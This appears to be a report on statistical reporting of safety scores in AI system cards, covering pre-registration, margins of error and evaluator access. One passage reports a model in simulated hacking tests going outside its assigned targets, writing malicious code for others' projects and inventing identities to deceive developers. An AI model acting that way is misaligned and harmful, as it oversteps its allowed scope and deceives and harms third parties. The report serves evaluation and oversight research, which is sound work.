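This is a good argument against publishing harmful prompts or successful jailbreaks. ISED also recommends withholding these from the public, and suggests sharing more with trusted institutions and with developers who need the details to fix a problem. It calls for evaluators to withhold many test questions too, so that future models can't learn the answers in training. It still recommends giving the public whatever description of the data is safe.

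Developers can safely publish the number of prompts, the number of failures and the margin of error in nearly every case. The main exception might be a very detailed breakdown, which an attacker could use to find a model's weakest subjects. But Anthropic already names such subjects. In the Opus 5.5 card, it reports that the model's harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. Adding the number of failures would have given an attacker little extra help.

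Outside evaluators also cannot fully replace publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe an earlier METR review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. METR's new access should allow a much deeper review, but a team investigating catastrophic risk is unlikely to check whether the over-refusal rate really fell by a quarter of a point. Readers could check that themselves if the card included the numbers.

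### A specimen entry

An entry that met the common demands would fill about a third of a page. The example below uses invented numbers for a developer comparing a new model with its predecessor.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | Harmless response rate, single requests about illegal drugs |
| New model | 955 of 1,000 answers harmless: 95.5% (95% Wilson interval 94.0% to 96.6%) |
| Previous model | 970 of 1,000: 97.0% (95.7% to 97.9%), re-run in the same week on the same prompts |
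| Change | −1.5 points (95% interval −2.7 to −0.3), calculated prompt by prompt |
| Agreement between models | Both harmless on 943 prompts; only the previous model on 27; only the new model on 12; neither on 18 |
| Prompts | 1,000 separate English requests, with no translations or rewordings; written by policy experts to be difficult, so not typical of users |
| Settings | Thinking on, no system prompt, no product safeguards, one answer per prompt |
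| Grader | Named model and version, with a published rubric |
| Human check | Experts, unaware of which model wrote each answer, re-marked all the failures and 200 random passes per model |
| Errors found, new model | 2 of 200 passes were harmful; 5 of 45 failures were harmless |
| Errors found, previous model | 2 of 200 passes were harmful; 3 of 30 failures were harmless |
| Changes since the last card | Same grader; 40 prompts replaced |
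| Withheld | Prompts and answers, which an outside evaluator has seen |

Without the row on agreement between models, a reader would have only the two totals and would have to treat the tests as separate samples. The margin of error for the difference would then be 1.7 points, and the 1.5-point drop could be due to chance. The four counts in that row reduce the margin to 1.2 points, so the drop exceeds sampling error.

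The human check makes the result less certain again. The experts confirmed 40 of the new model's failures. They also found that 1% of the sampled passes were harmful, which suggests about ten more failures among the 955 passes:

40 + 955 × 2/200 ≈ 50 failures, or a corrected score of 95.0%

The same calculation for the previous model gives

27 + 970 × 2/200 ≈ 37 failures, or 96.3%

The corrected drop is 1.3 points, close to the original. But two errors in 200 answers give only a very rough estimate of how often the grader misses harm. Including this uncertainty widens the margin of error from 1.2 to about 2.2 points, so the interval for the corrected change runs from roughly −3.5 to +1.

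A developer that published only the change and its interval would have reported a clear regression, even though some or all of it could be due to the grader. The experts could check this by reading the other 1,525 answers that the grader passed, which would take about 50 hours at two minutes each.

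## Could developers commit to a comparison before seeing the results?

Developers could commit to a comparison by pre-registering it, which means writing down the study's hypotheses, data, metric and analysis and depositing this plan before anyone sees the results. Websites such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted store these plans with a time stamp, and researchers can keep a plan private until they publish. No developer is known to have done this for the safety scores in a system card.

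A developer can currently wait until the tests have run before choosing which scores, settings and model snapshot to report, and which older model to compare against. Suppose there are three plausible older models, and the testers can switch the system prompt and the thinking mode on or off. That gives 12 versions of one comparison. If all the models are equally safe and the 12 results are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one version shows a significant improvement. The real chance is lower because the results are correlated. But readers can't correct for this selection, because they see only the comparisons the developer printed.

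This can happen without dishonesty. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how often people will repost something on social media. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least 10 reposts can be right almost 100% of the time. With the same data, a model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. Both are reasonable ways to frame the problem, but a researcher who has seen both results will be tempted to publish the first.

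### Evidence from heart trials

The best-known evidence that pre-registration matters comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

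All of the later trials had been registered in advance, and none of the earlier ones had. Registration required researchers to name their main outcome before the trial, whereas earlier researchers could measure several outcomes and emphasise whichever came out best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If researchers could have chosen that measure as the main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

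This suggests, but doesn't prove, that registration caused the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin don't claim to have shown cause and effect. All the trials after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around that time could also be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

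The 8% also looks low compared with other large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Some of the drop may therefore be due to the particular treatments the heart institute tested.

AI developers also have slightly different incentives from drug trial sponsors. A sponsor is usually disappointed when a trial finds no difference, but a developer often hopes to report "no significant regression", and a small test makes that result likely. A plan for a system card therefore has to specify the test size and the equivalence margin as well as the main scores.

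### What AI researchers have tried

Pre-registration has been slow to catch on in AI research. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) found only four papers in the main archive of language-processing research that mentioned it. The paper proposed forms for different kinds of study and recommended registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Workshops in 2019, 2020 and 2021 tried reviewing plans before results, and PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* collects the papers from one of them. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) saw no sign that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had changed practice.

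More recently, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers who use a language model to label data should register their method and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Because that model doesn't exist yet when they register, they can't adjust their prompts to get the answer they want from it. The proposal takes advantage of how often companies release models.

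Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models had to pick out AI-written reviews from a set written in 2020, when there should have been none. About 74% of the set-ups that produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next. The researchers then registered the experiment itself and waited for a new model. Seven set-ups had produced false findings on the previous model, and six of them did not on the new one. With only seven set-ups, the 95% Wilson interval for that share would run from 49% to 97%, even if the set-ups were independent.

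OpenAI has come closest to registering a release comparison, though it registered predictions about real use rather than a comparison of the scores in a card. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed old ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and counted how often it misbehaved. They used these counts to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour after release, and deposited the forecasts on OSF on March 6, 2026, before the model came out.

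The main hypothesis was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each rate would not change from the previous model. A second hypothesis compared the forecasts with estimates based on the challenging prompts that OpenAI uses in its system cards. The table gives the p-values, which are the probabilities of a result at least this favourable to the forecasts if they were no more accurate than the alternative.

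| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rates | Against the card's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts revised after release, before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Errors corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last row shows why the dated versions matter. Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat its result of 0.047 as confirmatory, even though it meets the usual 5% standard, because the team made the final corrections after seeing the outcomes. One correction changed a mistyped rate of 74 per 100,000 to the true 267.7. The mistake had made OpenAI's method look better.

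The team also registered how it would score the main hypothesis. On the registered average score, the forecasts did no better than the previous model's rates, though they beat those rates in 11 of 20 categories. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, doesn't mention in its text that the main hypothesis failed. It emphasises the categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the method did well. Those categories may be a sensible group to look at, but nobody can identify them until after release.

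The study also found that, across three releases, scores on the card's challenging prompts moved in the same direction as misbehaviour in real use in only 16 of 27 comparisons, though three of the other 11 were ties. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, for example, the unsafe rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on those prompts but rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT. A developer could therefore register a comparison of such scores, carry it out perfectly and still mislead readers about what users will encounter.

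### A plan for one release

Suppose a developer has just released model A and expects to replace it with model B in two months. The developer writes the comparison plan before model B is finished, so that nobody can choose tests on which B is already known to do well. It picks four primary scores and, with help from outside experts, sets an equivalence margin for each.

| Primary score | Expected rate | Margin | Prompts or scenarios per model |
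|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless response rate, single requests | 99% | 1 point | 2,500 |
| Over-refusal rate | 1% | 1 point | 2,500 |
| Refusal of malicious coding tasks | 90% | 5 points | 900 |
| Appropriate behaviour in conversations about self-harm | 90% | 5 points | 900 |

The last column uses the earlier formula for 80% power, with both rates equal and the margin in place of the difference between them. The developer wants to show that model B is no worse on any of the four scores, so B has to pass all four tests. If the tests are independent, B needs about a 95% chance of passing each one to have an 80% chance of passing them all, so 1.60 replaces 0.84 in the formula. This raises the number of prompts needed for the first score from about 1,600 to 2,500.

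The 900 conversation scenarios would be a big change from current practice, since Anthropic uses 12 for its election conversations. With 100 scenarios, the margin would have to be about 15 points, and the developer would have to defend a margin that large in public. Comparing the models scenario by scenario could reduce the number of scenarios needed, but the developer can't count on that in advance.

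Developers next freeze the prompts, the grader and the settings. The plan names the grading model and its version, includes its instructions, and specifies the system prompt, the thinking mode and whether product safeguards are on. It also covers answers that don't fit the categories. In their template, Thomas and colleagues ask for a rule on these invalid outputs, such as repeating the request once and then dropping it. A safety test should be stricter about dropping answers, because a model that produces garbled text on difficult requests might otherwise get a better score.

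The developer runs A and B in the same week, on the same prompts, with one answer per prompt, rather than copying A's scores from the last card. The four tests need 13,600 answers or conversations in all, and under the plan the developer can't stop early or add prompts after looking at the results. If testers looked at the results five times along the way and stopped as soon as they saw a significant difference, they would find one between two equally safe models about 14% of the time.

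The plan also fixes what the developer may conclude from each result:

- "No worse" requires a 95% interval that excludes a fall larger than the margin. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because B has to pass all four tests and extra tests only make that harder.
- "Improved" requires an interval entirely above zero. Here the developer has four chances to find something good, so the Bonferroni correction applies and each interval becomes about 1.27 times as wide.
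- "Worse" requires an ordinary 95% interval entirely below zero, with no correction, so as not to hide a regression.
- Anything else is "not established".

The directions are reversed for over-refusals, where a lower rate is better. A large test can show that a score is worse but still within the margin, and the card should then report both findings.

The registered test should apply to the version the developer intends to release. If the developer changes the model afterwards, it should repeat all four tests on a second, unused set of prompts and report both sets of results. Without this rule, it could keep adjusting the model until one snapshot passed. A model that is worse by exactly the margin on one score has a 2.5% chance of passing that test by luck. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 22%.

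Finally, the developer deposits the plan with a third party, such as a research registry or a government institute, where it can stay sealed until release day. To prove that the prompts haven't changed, the developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file of prompts. Changing a single letter in the file would change the code, but nobody can work out the prompts from the code. The file should include some random text so that outsiders can't confirm a guess about its contents by calculating the code themselves.

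van Miltenburg and colleagues warn that a dishonest researcher could register several plans and reveal only the one that worked. The third party can prevent this by accepting one plan per release and publishing a list of all the plans it holds. If the developer later drops a test, readers will see that a result is missing.

### Would the plan survive a real release?

Developers have to change their tests as models improve. In its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection because recent models had saturated them, scoring so close to perfect that the tests could no longer tell the models apart. A plan that lasted for years would soon be useless, so this one covers a single release. When the developer introduces a harder test, it can run both models on the old and new versions once to show readers how the change affects the scores. It should also keep running the old test,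 because even a saturated test can reveal a large regression.

Time is a more serious problem, because companies adjust their models until shortly before launch. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had three days to test a "near-final" version of Astra. Computers could probably produce and grade the single answers in the plan above within that time, but 900 long conversations per model, with expert checks on the grading, might take longer. A developer short of time could register fewer primary scores, since two well-measured comparisons would be more useful than 20 rushed ones.

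A published plan could also reveal test content or encourage the developer to train for the test. Sealing the plan hides it from outsiders, but the developer's staff could still train the model on the prompts, deliberately or by accident. In a small study by Hofman and colleagues, six PhD students tried out a pre-registration form for predictive models. When asked what they would do if the final test went badly, three described going back to the test data in ways that could have made their results unreliable. It would therefore be safer for the third party to write the prompts and keep them until the model is ready.

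Søgaard and colleagues raise the related problem that researchers can look at their data first and then register only the hypotheses that seem likely to succeed. AI developers test their models throughout training, so they usually know roughly how a new model will score. They can solve most of this problem by writing the plan when the previous model comes out, and new prompts help with the rest. Søgaard and colleagues also point out that if researchers must register before looking at the data, each dataset allows only one registered study. That would burden academics who share a few public datasets, but developers already write new prompts regularly.

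Developers sometimes have to build a test after training the model. OpenAI built two of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training, so it couldn't have trained the model on them. OpenAI added this explanation to the card six days after publishing it. A dated deposit, made once the tests were ready but before anyone ran Astra on them, would have let readers check both this explanation and whether OpenAI had adjusted the tests after seeing Astra's results.

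### Findings nobody planned

The best objection to pre-registration is that the most important safety findings are often surprises. The UK's AI Security Institute built a new test for Astra, based on recent incidents in which models had attacked real open-source software. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra went outside its assigned targets in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access. It wrote malicious code for other people's projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went outside its targets in 2 of 500 samples.

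A registered comparison of refusal rates would have missed all of this. If pre-registration led a company to spend less time looking for new problems, it could make models less safe. Søgaard and colleagues raise a similar concern about research in general, that a badge for registered studies might push students towards low-risk, predictable questions.

The usual way to handle changes of plan is to label the results. A card could mark each one as planned, planned but amended, or exploratory, and give the date and reason for any amendment. Hofman and colleagues' form has a field for changes of plan, and van Miltenburg and colleagues accept such changes as long as the final report explains them. Testers may have found an exploratory result by looking in many places, so its size and statistical significance are less reliable. It isn't necessarily less important, though. A single confirmed case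 of a model sabotaging someone's software needs attention whatever its label.

Exploratory findings can also lead to planned tests. If testers discover a new kind of misbehaviour in one model, the developer can add it to the sealed plan for the next model and test whether the problem has improved. In the meantime, the developer should try to fix the problem without waiting for a statistically significant result.

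### Weaker substitutes

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already commit in advance to levels of dangerous capability that trigger extra safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). These thresholds limit a company's freedom to decide afterwards what counts as dangerous, but they leave room for judgement. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached a threshold, although its tests hadn't clearly shown that it had. Readers also can't use a threshold of this kind to judge whether a fall of two points in a refusal rate matters.

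The frameworks also do little to show that safeguards work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% on this point because the developer hadn't shown in advance why its measures would be sufficient.

Some developers use a fixed procedure instead. The team behind the Swiss open model Apertus runs the same kind of manual evaluation on every release candidate and uses the report to decide whether to release it, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026). The team tests in five languages and gives early access to outside evaluators, including a Swiss federal laboratory that looks at chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A fixed procedure makes it harder to skip an inconvenient test, but someone still has to decide how large a drop is acceptable.

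Independent re-runs are the best check on an improvement that a developer has already claimed. If the improvement was a fluke, it has only a 2.5% chance of being significant again on new prompts. But an outside team that repeats only the published comparisons won't find a regression that the developer left out.

| Substitute | What it fixes in advance | What the developer can still choose afterwards |
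|---|---|---|
| Thresholds in a safety framework | The level of dangerous ability that requires more safeguards | Which everyday scores to print, and beside which model |
| The same evaluation for every release candidate | The test procedure | How large a fall counts as a regression |
| An independent re-run | Nothing, but it checks the printed result | Which results to print in the first place |
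| A forecast of behaviour after release | The predicted rates and how to score them | Which test scores to put in the card |

Developers could most easily prevent selective reporting by ending each card with a list of the scores, settings and older models that the next card will include. The list would take perhaps half a page and need no third party. A developer could still change the list, but would have to explain why.
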